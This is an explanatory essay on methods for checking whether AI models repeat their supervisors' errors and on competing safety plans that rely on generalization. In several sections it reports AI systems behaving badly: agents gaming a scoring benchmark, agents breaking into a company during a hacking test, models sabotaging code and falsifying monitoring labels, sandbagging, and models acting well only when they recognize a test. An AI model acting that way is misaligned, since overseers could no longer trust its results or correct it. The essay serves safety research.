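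Two equally accurate models can differ in how many of their supervisors' mistakes they repeat. Suppose non-experts label 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 200 wrong, and two models trained on the labels each answer 80 percent of the questions correctly. One model is wrong on the same 200 questions as the non-experts. The other's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, so only about 40 fall on the same questions.

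Researchers can find or create such questions. They can also look for indirect signs of imitation, such as contradictions between a model's answers.

### Non-experts supervise, experts check

In a sandwiching experiment, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts supervise the model, and the experts, who took no part in the supervision, judge the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) credits the technique to Cotra (2021), with a forerunner in Irving and Askell (2019). For tasks that nobody can supervise, Bowkis and colleagues recommend stand-ins that are easy for an expert to supervise and hard for anyone else.

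For example, a model could be trained on X-rays labeled by medical students, and senior radiologists could review the ones the students misread. A truthful model that can read the X-rays would agree with the radiologists, while an imitator would repeat the students' diagnoses.

Researchers also use sandwiching to test oversight methods. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who cannot fully specify or check a piece of software. The measure of success is how close the result comes to what expert supervision would have achieved.

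In their RLHF experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues used a design close to sandwiching. Readers with little time judged a model's answers, and people without a time limit had already determined which answers were correct. Based on the readers' rising approval alone, the model would have seemed to be improving. Although the setup was later criticized, it exposed errors that the readers had missed.

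A model can also pass by imitating the experts. It has read textbooks and radiologists' reports, so it may answer as a radiologist would even though students supplied its labels. It would then be wrong wherever radiologists are wrong. For Agent N+1, no group is more expert than the best reviewers and able to catch those errors.

The experts' verdicts may depend on AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking facts in AI outputs. An AI assistant made the checkers more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. If the experts in a sandwiching experiment use an assistant similar to the model under test, their agreement with the model is weaker evidence that it is truthful.

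### Results that appeared after training

Researchers can ask a model to predict results published after its training data ends, and ask experts for their own predictions. The informative results are those that surprised the experts, because an imitator would predict what the experts expected, while a truthful model would give its own forecast. That forecast may also be wrong, so a wrong prediction does not prove imitation.

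*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) built such a test from conference papers. It has 1,585 human-verified examples, each with at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the cutoff of GPT-4.1, the model behind its prediction system. On unpublished projects, the system was right 63.6 percent of the time, but that average does not show how it did on results that surprised experts.

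Researchers have also applied the idea to other sciences. *SciPredict* (2026) uses natural science experiments published after March 2025, with web search turned off so that models could not look up the results. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) had models write theories from what was known up to June 2025, then compared their predictions with papers from the next six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the evaluator, so the ground truth in that test depends partly on another model's judgment.

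Researchers probably write up ideas that worked more often than ideas that failed, so a model could score well on published results by being optimistic. There may also be few results from after a recent model's training cutoff. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, but the findings would have to carry over to stronger models.

The method also covers only questions that a later experiment can settle. Reviewers could check those answers by waiting, but if they wait to see whether Agent N+1 is scheming, they may find out only after it has done harm.

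### Errors that researchers plant

Researchers can give a supervisor a flawed rule, such as approving every safety report that cites more than 20 studies. They then test the model on reports where the rule gives the wrong answer, such as one that cites many studies but describes a dangerous agent. A truthful model would call the agent dangerous, while a model imitating the supervisor would call it safe. Experiments with "quirky" models and with OpenAI's artificial supervisors, which got the longest questions wrong, are versions of this test.

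In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on text that deliberately included both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problems. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would assign the correct answer a probability of 50 percent.

In Krestnikov's experiments, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer a 59.0 percent share when the wrong answers were random. When the wrong answers followed a coherent false rule, the correct answer's share was only 43.5 to 48.8 percent at every model size. Krestnikov attributes the shares below 50 percent to the length of the answers. He also made it possible for models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters to learn when the false rule applied. This moved the correct answer's share from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 points below it,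 although the correct answer was still more likely than the false answer the rule selected.

His results also show how a planted-error test can make a model look more truthful than it is. Researchers usually compare the correct answer with the one wrong answer that occurred, and by that measure the same 86-million-parameter model chose correctly 87.4 percent of the time. Suppose half of the training answers are correct and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong forms, so that each wrong form makes up 5 percent of the data. A model that copies these frequencies prefers the correct answer to any one wrong form by ten to one, without any preference for truth.

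The answer key can be wrong too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) planted faults in 60 cases that depend on which clauses in a set of documents apply. An AI system built the answer key, and human readers who checked it reached a different outcome in 18 cases, often because the AI had overlooked a clause in a newer document. They also checked 40 answers that were supposed to be correct and accepted only 23. A model that objected to one of the other 17 might have been right, but the test would have counted the objection as a false alarm.

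A model that resists a planted error may still copy a natural one, because it has read many examples of people trusting long reports but has never seen the rule about 20 studies. The test would then underestimate how readily the model imitates its real reviewers.

### Reviewing disagreements

A developer can save expert time by sending experts only the cases where the model and its supervisor disagree. If the model is truthful and knows more than its supervisor, the experts should usually agree with the model. An imitator would rarely disagree with its supervisor, and its few disagreements would mostly be its own mistakes.

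*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) compared model predictions with human labels on two datasets for detecting hallucinations, meaning claims in a summary that the source text does not support. In about 9 percent of examples, a GPT model and a Gemini model both contradicted the human label. Two people reviewed 141 cases in which the models' predictions conflicted with the label, and chose "hallucination" in 83 percent of those from one dataset and 73 percent of those from the other. When only the GPT model contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with it just 8 and 30 percent of the time on the two datasets.

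Disagreement from the GPT model alone was therefore weak evidence that a label was bad. The higher figures count how often reviewers chose "hallucination", not how often they agreed with the models, and the paper notes that reviewers tended to choose it at any hint of inconsistency.

Reviewing disagreements cannot find errors that the model and its supervisor share. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data for online shops, measured such errors by having an expert check 400 cases in which the labeling system and a majority of several language models agreed. The expert overturned 12 (3 percent) and was unsure about six. At that rate, 9,000 agreed cases would include about 270 errors that a review of disagreements would miss.

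Having experts review a model's disagreements with its supervisor works worst on a perfect imitator, because it never disagrees. The experts would have nothing to review, and the developer might take the lack of disagreements as a sign of quality. Auditing a random sample of agreements helps, provided the auditors do not share the supervisor's mistakes.

People who have already given a verdict may also be slow to change it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with and without seeing an AI panel's output, which contained some planted errors. They agreed with the planted errors much less than with the correct output, but they revised only 17 percent of their ratings when the AI was correct and 21 percent when it was wrong. Some ratings may not have needed revising, but a developer should probably have someone other than a label's author judge whether the model was right to contradict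 it.

### Answers that contradict one another

When nobody knows the correct answer, researchers can still check whether a model's answers are consistent. A truthful reporter with coherent beliefs should give compatible answers to related questions. An imitator may contradict itself, because the people it imitates do. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) points out that a single contradiction shows that a model's decisions cannot be trusted to be correct, but that proving consistency is usually hard.

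Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on predictions of real events. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50 percent chance of winning an election and a 60 percent chance of losing. Someone who sold one-dollar bets on both outcomes at those prices would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, whoever won. The researchers checked forecasts against ten logical rules and measured contradictions by the profit that a trader could guarantee. They then compared these scores with the forecasters' errors once the events had happened.

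The table shows the correlation between contradictions and forecasting error for some of the rules. A value near 1 means that forecasters with more contradictions also made worse forecasts.

| Rule | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chance of "A and B" fits the separate chances | 0.68 | 0.54 |
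| Chances of A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Chance of "A or B" fits the separate chances | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some rules were informative, but others were useless on one or both sets of questions. Stronger models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general exam correlated with forecasting errors at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, so the ten rules together predicted those errors only slightly better than an unrelated measure of ability.

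In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before a question and measured how much the model's answers changed. For example, they put a sentence about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Across 16 models, stable answers were more often correct. Stability distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.917 on arithmetic and 0.823 on short factual questions, but only 0.597 on high-school statistics.

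A model whose answers stay the same under harmless changes may still change them under social pressure. In an example from *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), a model named the correct vice-president of the International Mathematical Union every time, but its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent when the prompt showed a consensus of peers in favor of someone else. Following the consensus resembles imitation, though a truthful model might also treat it as evidence.

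As with the label-free methods, none of these checks would catch an imitator whose picture of its reviewers is coherent.

### Trends as the gap widens

Researchers cannot yet test people supervising a far more capable model, but they can have one model supervise a more capable one, vary the capability gap between them, and extrapolate the trend. As the student model becomes more capable, a truthful one should repeat fewer of its supervisor's mistakes because it knows more, while an imitator should repeat more of them because it gets better at predicting its supervisor.

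In OpenAI's experiments, larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. This is encouraging, but the supervisors were small models, which may be harder to imitate than people. The share of the performance gap that students recovered rose with their size on the language tasks but fell on chess.

A trend can also end just beyond the range anyone has measured. In another of OpenAI's chess experiments, researchers fine-tuned models only on puzzles with difficulty ratings up to a limit between 800 and 1,300. The models generally improved on harder puzzles too, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 and above, they did about as well as before fine-tuning or slightly worse. A developer who could check only puzzles rated below 1,500 would have wrongly expected gains on those hardest puzzles.

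*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, each with an Elo rating, as in chess. A player's rating rises linearly with its general ability, but is flat where the player is too weak for the task and where further ability does not help. The paper applies this model to four games, including debate and finding a backdoor hidden in code.

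Suppose both players are on the flat part at the bottom. The stronger one can improve for a while without changing the results, so oversight looks stable. Once it reaches the slope, it starts to win more often. Under the standard Elo formula, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 24 percent at a gap of 200 points and to 9 percent at 400. Measurements from the flat part would not have predicted this fall unless the developer already knew where the slope began.

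### Ground truth in the test, none in use

A test that scores a model against known answers can't cover the questions the developer will rely on the model for, because nobody knows those answers. Consistency checks don't need known answers, but Paleka and colleagues could tell which consistency rules were informative only because they knew how the predicted events had turned out.

Adding more test questions does not remove this limit. Suppose a developer finds 300 questions that reviewers got wrong, and the model repeats none of the mistakes. Standard statistics then give 95 percent confidence that the model repeats fewer than about 1 percent of such mistakes on questions of the same kind. This bound does not cover questions that are too hard for anyone to answer, because the 300 included none of them.

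A model might treat the two groups differently without any intent to deceive. It might answer from its own knowledge on subjects where people have published corrections, and predict the reviewers' opinion on other subjects. It might also recognize that it is being tested. Canavan and colleagues call the resulting failures "silent" because the developer has no correct answers to check the model's against.

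### A theory of generalization or a better judge

Bowkis and colleagues name two ways to close this gap. A developer could understand generalization well enough to predict how a model trained on a proxy will behave on the true task, without evaluating that behavior. Or the developer could get better at evaluating the true task, well enough to check the prediction directly.

A useful theory would have to predict results before researchers see them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tried this on a small scale, with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. It tested whether the similarity between a weak supervisor and an untrained student predicted how much the student would gain from training. According to Li and Cai, the work shows that gains depend on how well the two models complement each other, not only on their accuracy.

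Bowkis and colleagues propose testing different training proxies on research problems completed after a model's cutoff. A theory that correctly ranked the proxies in advance, across many subjects and model sizes, would deserve some trust. Existing proofs depend on facts that nobody can measure for human supervisors, such as whether a model can represent the supervisors' errors.

The other route is mostly scalable oversight. Bowkis and colleagues note that a protocol good enough to evaluate the true task could also be used to train the model on that task directly. They expect that training on a proxy and using the protocol only to check the result may still take fewer resources.

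*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers one method for questions that no single expert can answer. A specialist who does not know the right option may still be able to rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one wrong option at random. A model's wrong answers will match the excluded option a third of the time, so if the model picks that option on 10 percent of questions, it is wrong on about 30 percent. But if experts mostly rule out the obvious mistakes, this method will underestimate the error rate of a model that makes subtle ones.

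The pieces of a safety assessment may be almost as hard to judge as the whole. One piece might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about Agent N+1, and Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about such questions. Scalable oversight is also little used in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

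### Training on the test

A test result is informative only if truthful models and imitators would score differently. Suppose truthful models pass a test 90 percent of the time and imitators 30 percent, so that a pass favors truthfulness by three to one. If the developer trains a model until it passes, both kinds will pass almost every time, and the ratio falls to about one to one.

Forecasting research results has been used as a test, but models are now being trained to do it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to pick the better of two research ideas, and its accuracy rose from 20.1 to 77.1 percent. Some of the skill carried over to other fields. But the starting score was far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of the gain may have come from learning how to answer.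 Whatever the cause, a high score after this training doesn't show what the model would have predicted without it.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions under one consistency rule. The forecasts became more consistent under that rule, but not reliably under the others, and they did not become reliably more accurate. The researchers point out that a forecaster that answers "50 percent" to everything would satisfy several of the rules.

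A test can also become less reliable when developers use it to choose among many models. Suppose 100 training methods all produce imitators, and each imitator has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. If the developer then keeps a model that passed, that model is still an imitator.

Nine Anthropic agents searched for weak-to-strong methods with no limit on submissions. Wen and colleagues found that the agents picked out the five test questions they were least sure of, submitted both possible answers to each, and kept whichever raised the score. On mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer in the data was often the right one. A score produced this way is weak evidence of whether a method draws out what a model knows.

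A developer can hold back some tests and use each only once. This requires a steady supply of new questions with known answers, which are scarcest for the tasks that matter most.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Suppose a developer has run ten studies of Agent N+1, and all ten came out favorable. Each study has a 90 percent chance of a favorable result if the agent is safe and a 30 percent chance if it is not, so each favors "safe" by three to one. If the studies are independent, the ratios multiply:

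3^10 = 59,049

With even odds at the start, the developer would put the chance that the agent is unsafe at about one in 59,000.

Now suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption, such as that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in actual use. There is a 20 percent chance that the assumption is false, and in that case every study comes out favorable regardless of whether the agent is safe. The chance of ten favorable results is then:

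if safe: 0.8 × 0.9^10 + 0.2 ≈ 0.479

if unsafe: 0.8 × 0.3^10 + 0.2 ≈ 0.200

The combined ratio is 0.479 / 0.200, or about 2.4 to one. If the odds start even, the agent has about a 29 percent chance of being unsafe. Better studies would not help much. Even if safe agents always passed and unsafe agents never passed while the assumption held, an unsafe agent would still get ten favorable results 20 percent of the time, so the ratio could not exceed five to one.

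The table shows what happens as the number of studies grows, if all of them are favorable.

| Number of studies | Ratio if the studies are independent | Ratio with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1.5 |

After three or four studies, each further success weakens the evidence. If the assumption held, even a safe agent would pass all ten studies only about 35 percent of the time, so a perfect record is a sign that the assumption is false. In this example, a perfect record raises the chance that it is false from 20 to about 59 percent.

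An eleventh favorable study with the same assumption would lower the ratio to about 2.3. An equally good study that did not depend on the assumption would raise it to about 7. Checking the assumption would help more. If the developer could reduce the chance that the assumption is false from 20 percent to 1 percent, the ten studies would favor "safe" by about 35 to one, still far below 59,000.

Sandwiching, planted errors and knowledge-cutoff tests use different methods to detect imitation, but they all assume that a model answers questions the same way whether or not the answers are known. If that is false, an imitator could pass all of them.

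Developers will not have a list of the assumptions or their probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to AI agents with the same weights and training, reviewers with the same biases, and research that uses the same concepts. Developers can easily spot two papers that use the same method, but other links are harder to find because a group of papers can be dependent as a whole even when every pair is independent.

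Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping such links with Bayesian networks, as safety engineers sometimes do. They doubt that existing oversight protocols can account for these links. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, and has no good way to combine uncertain findings that may all be wrong for the same reason.

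## How much should a safety plan depend on generalization?

Safety plans differ in how much they rely on a model answering the same way whether or not anyone can check its answers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the original weak-to-strong experiments with Burns and colleagues, wrote in 2023 that superhuman AI systems should "know" if they're acting safely. Even if he is right, a developer still has to get the model to act on that knowledge when nobody can check whether it does.

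### Leike: build a researcher that people can still follow

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Jan Leike said that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research. He relies on a similar idea in *Alignment is not solved*, where he plans to build an AI researcher about as good as people. People could check its work, and it would then work out how to align a superintelligence.

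His main evidence is that alignment improved during 2025 while developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Simple additions to the training data had large effects. Agentic misalignment, in which a model harms people while carrying out a task, fell to essentially zero.

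Leike also argues that much of the research already has a score that an automated researcher can try to raise, such as performance gap recovered (PGR) for weak-to-strong methods. Models that lack the judgment to choose good experiments could try many, filter the findings and repeatedly replicate the most interesting ones. Wen and colleagues add that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would "unlock bootstrapping" on problems that have no score.

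In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had worked on ten alignment failures. Their best method against deception also worked on new kinds of data and on a model 4.5 times larger, and it beat ideas from experienced researchers. This is better evidence of transfer than the earlier attempt with Sonnet 4 provided, but the automated researchers still had benchmarks they could use to identify the best method.

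A reader's comment on Leike's essay points out a weakness in the plan. An agent that writes a codebase makes dozens of judgment calls, such as what to plot and which patterns to report, so reviewers can't isolate the fuzzy part and check it. Replicating a result with the same model may also just repeat the model's mistakes.

A near-zero score on one set of scenarios also doesn't establish how models behave in others. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published four case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying AI-monitoring labels and coaching whistleblowers. Case studies don't show how common such behavior is, and Leike's claim concerned Anthropic's own models and tests.

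### Christiano: the bets on generalization may all fail together

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who again leads the Alignment Research Center, estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI. He calls attempts to shape generalization a promising set of bets, but "very correlated with one another". Five methods that each fail 30 percent of the time would all fail together about once in 400 cases if their failures were independent, but 30 percent of the time if they all failed from the same cause.

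The cause he has in mind is training-gaming, in which a model does whatever training is most likely to reinforce. Such a model would avoid getting caught misbehaving but would not necessarily behave well. He sees early signs of this in current systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

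Christiano's alternative is to explain mechanically why a model behaves well in training and use the explanation to predict when it will stop doing so. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center says this work is based on never assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior.

One of his examples asks whether numbers below 2^30, about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Score each even case +1 and each odd case −1, and estimate the average. Suppose someone tests 100 numbers and finds 60 even cases and 40 odd ones:

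sampling estimate: (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.2

mechanistic estimate: (60 − 40) / 2^30 ≈ 0.00000002

The sampling estimate assumes that the untested numbers resemble the tested ones, while the mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and adjusts only for the numbers tested. Similarly, a hundred honest answers from Agent N+1 would be weak evidence about its other answers until someone could explain why those hundred were honest.

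Rare failures are another reason for this caution. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC considers failures with a probability below one in a billion. If the probability is one in ten billion, a billion test runs have only about a 10 percent chance of producing even one failure. But the probability can rise sharply when the inputs change.

ARC is far from being able to do this for a real assistant. Its best estimators beat sampling on simple networks, on average over random settings of the networks' parameters. The researcher writes that nobody at ARC seems able to spell out how to detect that a model did well "for the wrong reasons", which would expose a model that imitates its supervisor. The LessWrong critique *ARC's research agenda* praises some of the mathematics but questions its value for safety. Its author discloses that ARC had turned down their application.

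Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He presents the work as a backup in case ordinary methods fail.

### Carlsmith: a science of generalization

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI only on safe inputs, where it has no chance to cause a catastrophe. It must then behave well on dangerous inputs the first time. Such generalization is not always hard. For example, Carlsmith's best friend Bob has never had a chance to kill him, but Carlsmith is confident that Bob wouldn't take one.

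His plan has four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, using accurate evaluations.
2. Make sure it isn't faking this to influence what people expect of it.
3. Learn enough about generalization to extend the good behavior to dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

To explain the third step, he imagines an AI that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins football team. Its developers have trained it not to press a button that would give it more computing power. They could keep fans of the Jets and the Patriots out of training, then test whether the AI presses the button when it meets them. If it doesn't, it probably won't press it when it meets Dolphins fans either, since the groups don't differ in any important way.

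For an AI, gaining a real opportunity to take power may be unlike any change that developers can study safely. Carlsmith therefore recommends raising an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, and testing it again before giving it any. He also wants tools for understanding how a model works. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) likewise argues that testing is not enough, because networks that perform equally well in training can generalize differently.

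The second step worries Carlsmith most, because a scheming AI tries to behave exactly like a safe one. He says of automating alignment research that "we have a real shot", but there are many ways to fail.

### The skeptics

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of such plans, objected to their reliance on both human labels and generalization. He argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model that learns their judgments faithfully also learns their errors. He added that developers would have to make alignment achieved in safe conditions hold in dangerous conditions that are very different.

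Nate Soares developed a related argument, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities generalize to new situations but its alignment does not. The review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* compares this with the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. Its author thinks the two sides partly assume different amounts of human supervision, and is mostly pessimistic.

Experiments in earlier sections show both patterns. Training on mathematics improved conversation, while labels from a weak supervisor made some chess models worse. None of those models had a chance to take power, so the experiments can't show whether Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is right.

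Carlsmith replies that an AI only has to refuse to start turning itself into a vastly more powerful one, not stay aligned throughout the process. Each generation then has to get only the next one right. But the risk accumulates. If each of ten handovers had an independent 5 percent chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that early AIs doing research are less likely to scheme than to produce plausible but wrong solutions that convince people they have solved alignment. Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but treat the difficulty as a set of research problems that may be solvable.

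Some people inside the AI labs are pessimistic too. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned", so its disagreement with Leike is mainly about what we can infer from them about later models.

### What generalization and oversight need from each other

Better judges could reduce a plan's dependence on generalization. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tested this by having a strong model argue about each question. The researchers trained a weak model on correct labels with these arguments in its prompt, had it label new questions, and trained the strong model on those labels. Debate helped the weak model extract reliable information from an unreliable strong model. On OpenAI's language tasks, adding debate worked better than weak-to-strong training alone.

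The researchers also found that a group of weak models made better use of the long arguments than a single one. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong on:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If the same persuasive argument fools all three, the majority is still wrong 20 percent of the time. Human reviewers who share a misconception about Agent N+1 would be closer to this case. The experiment can't show whether debate improves labels on questions where experts are wrong.

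A plan that relies on generalization still needs oversight to supply more accurate labels and to show whether training on an easier task has carried over to the real one. Oversight also depends on generalization, because nobody can hold a debate about everything a model does. The judges have to generalize too, because some of the smaller questions in a debate are disputed. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting up a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether the parts of alignment research are easier to judge.

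The number of studies behind a safety assessment also makes it hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest "compactification", in which an agent replaces a large body of research with a few new studies. The agent scores well if a second agent can predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. People would then have less to read and fewer hidden links between studies to find. But a good score would show only that the new studies reflect the old ones, including any mistake the old ones all share.

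The two approaches work together best when checking takes a lot of work but is possible. A developer could let the model work on its own, then use debate to check a random sample of the results. Because the sample would come from actual use, it would test the model on the same kinds of questions it is used for. This stops working if even a debate can't settle the question, or if the model can tell which results people will check.

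### A model that behaves well where it expects a check

In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), Yang, Shen and colleagues looked for a simple form of this problem. They trained strong models on a weak model's labels while also rewarding a conflicting goal, such as being helpful when the labels concerned harmlessness. They then checked whether the strong models made mistakes on cases that they could have judged correctly but the weak model could not.

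These mistakes appeared in every setting the researchers tried and became worse as the gap between the models grew. Adding a model of intermediate size reduced them only somewhat. The researchers call this "weak-to-strong deception", but the models may not have intended to deceive anyone. The conflicting reward may simply have more influence where the supervisor's labels carry little information.

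Later work suggests that the same gap can appear even when the model has no second goal. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) analyzes strong models that become confidently wrong on examples in their teacher's blind spots. To a developer, this looks the same as deception because the supervisor can't see the errors.

Anthropic researchers are also testing defenses against models that do this on purpose. In a June 2026 project described on the company's blog, a red team simulates scheming models that, for example, hold back effort on alignment research, to see whether training can stop them. A benchmark from May collects transcripts that exploit the blind spots of AI monitors.

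#### How well do models recognize tests?

To behave well only when people are watching, a model has to recognize when they are. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models are probably better at this, and Christiano wrote in 2026 that AI systems are "already fully aware that they are being evaluated".

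Leike thinks this awareness has only a small effect on the results. His team used methods that look inside a model to estimate the effect, and found a training dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests. After they removed the dataset, the model was much less aware of tests and also much less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding bad behavior, measured misalignment should have risen. But the team may have removed only the signs of awareness that it could measure, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

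Leike and Christiano may both be right, because a model can recognize a test without acting differently. But as AI agents take over writing tests, the tests could become easier to recognize. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from clues that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check.

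#### Why a thousand good results may mean little

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Agent N+1 behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and a 90 percent chance that it always behaves well. The developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no bad behavior. The table shows how likely the first case still is, depending on how often such an agent would fail to recognize a test.

| Tests that the agent fails to recognize | Chance that it behaves well only in tests, after 1,000 good results |
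|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 200,000 |

A thousand good results are excellent evidence if the agent fails to recognize one test in a hundred, but almost worthless if it fails to recognize only one in ten thousand. The developer usually doesn't know which row of the table applies. The last two rows are also too optimistic, because real tests resemble one another and an agent that recognizes one will probably recognize many.

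Training on such tests can make misalignment worse. Christiano describes an AI that has drifted toward a long-term goal and wants people to deploy it as widely as possible. It would try to look aligned in every evaluation, so training would reinforce the drift.

A supervisor imitator could produce the same clean record without recognizing tests at all.

#### What defenders propose

Carlsmith discusses several ways to get better evidence. Researchers can study the ingredients of scheming separately, such as awareness of being tested and long-term goals, so that no model has all of them at once. They can deliberately train a scheming model and learn which signs reveal its scheming. They can also create a fake opportunity to seize power and see whether the AI takes it.

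A capable AI may see through a fake opportunity. Developers might get around this by editing the model's internal activations to change what it believes, which wouldn't require a convincing scene, or by adding noise to its internal workings in the hope that the model reveals what it is hiding. Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on fake opportunities.

Training a model against a deception detector makes the detector less reliable, as it would any other test, and may produce a model that hides its deception better. Carlsmith thinks that using the detector only to choose between finished models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

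### When would generalization be enough?

The table shows when a safety plan could rely on generalization alone, when it could use generalization alongside other safeguards, and when generalization would be misleading.

| | Enough by itself | Useful as one part of a plan | False confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers in actual use** | Usually become known later | People can establish some at high cost | Never become known in time |
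| **Tests compared with actual use** | Similar in every way that matters | Different in ways that developers can study | Different in unknown ways |
| **The model's view of tests** | Can't recognize them, or has no reason to act differently | Fails to recognize some of them | Recognizes them and may act differently |
| **Reviewers' mistakes** | Rare or random | Known in part, so developers can test whether the model repeats them | Shared by everyone who checks |
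| **A wrong answer** | Does limited damage that people can repair | Triggers another safeguard | Does damage that nobody can undo |

A spam filter fits the first column. It classifies messages that nobody has labeled, but users notice its mistakes and the developer can retrain it. Developers can rely on generalization here without knowing exactly why it works.

The middle column requires safeguards that fail for different reasons. Debate, for example, doesn't help if the judges share the model's misconception. The developer also has to decide in advance what to do when the safeguards give conflicting results, so that people don't ignore a warning.

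One entry in the last column does not always make a plan fail. If reviewers share a mistake but its consequences soon become obvious, people can correct it, as physicists eventually did with the aether. The danger comes when nobody can detect the mistake before it causes irreversible damage.

Leike's plan would begin in the middle column, because the first automated researchers would be about as able as the people checking them, and those people could investigate a disputed result at length. As the agents improve, the questions in their safety assessments would move toward the last column. Carlsmith is particularly worried that developers might not notice when they can no longer evaluate a model accurately, since they would then go on rewarding bad behavior. Audit scores could keep rising while this happened.
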